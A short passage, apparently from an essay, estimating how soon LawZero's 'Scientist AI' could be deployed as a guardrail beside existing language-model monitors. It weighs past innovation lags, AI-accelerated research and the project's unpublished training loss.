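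However, a guardrail could run beside the leading language models instead of replacing them, as an addition to a company's existing monitors. The two-year median age of Barnett's innovations may therefore be a better guide to how long the earliest version will take than the seven years that diffusion models took. This applies mainly to the fine-tuned guardrail, which lacks the guarantees of a Predictor trained from scratch.

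AI-run research could shorten the lag for every method, including Scientist AI's rivals. Some past delays seem avoidable. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. But the speedup METR measured was on well-scoped tasks, and building Scientist AI isn't one yet, because LawZero hasn't published a formula for the Predictor's training loss or a test of how close its answers are to the posterior.
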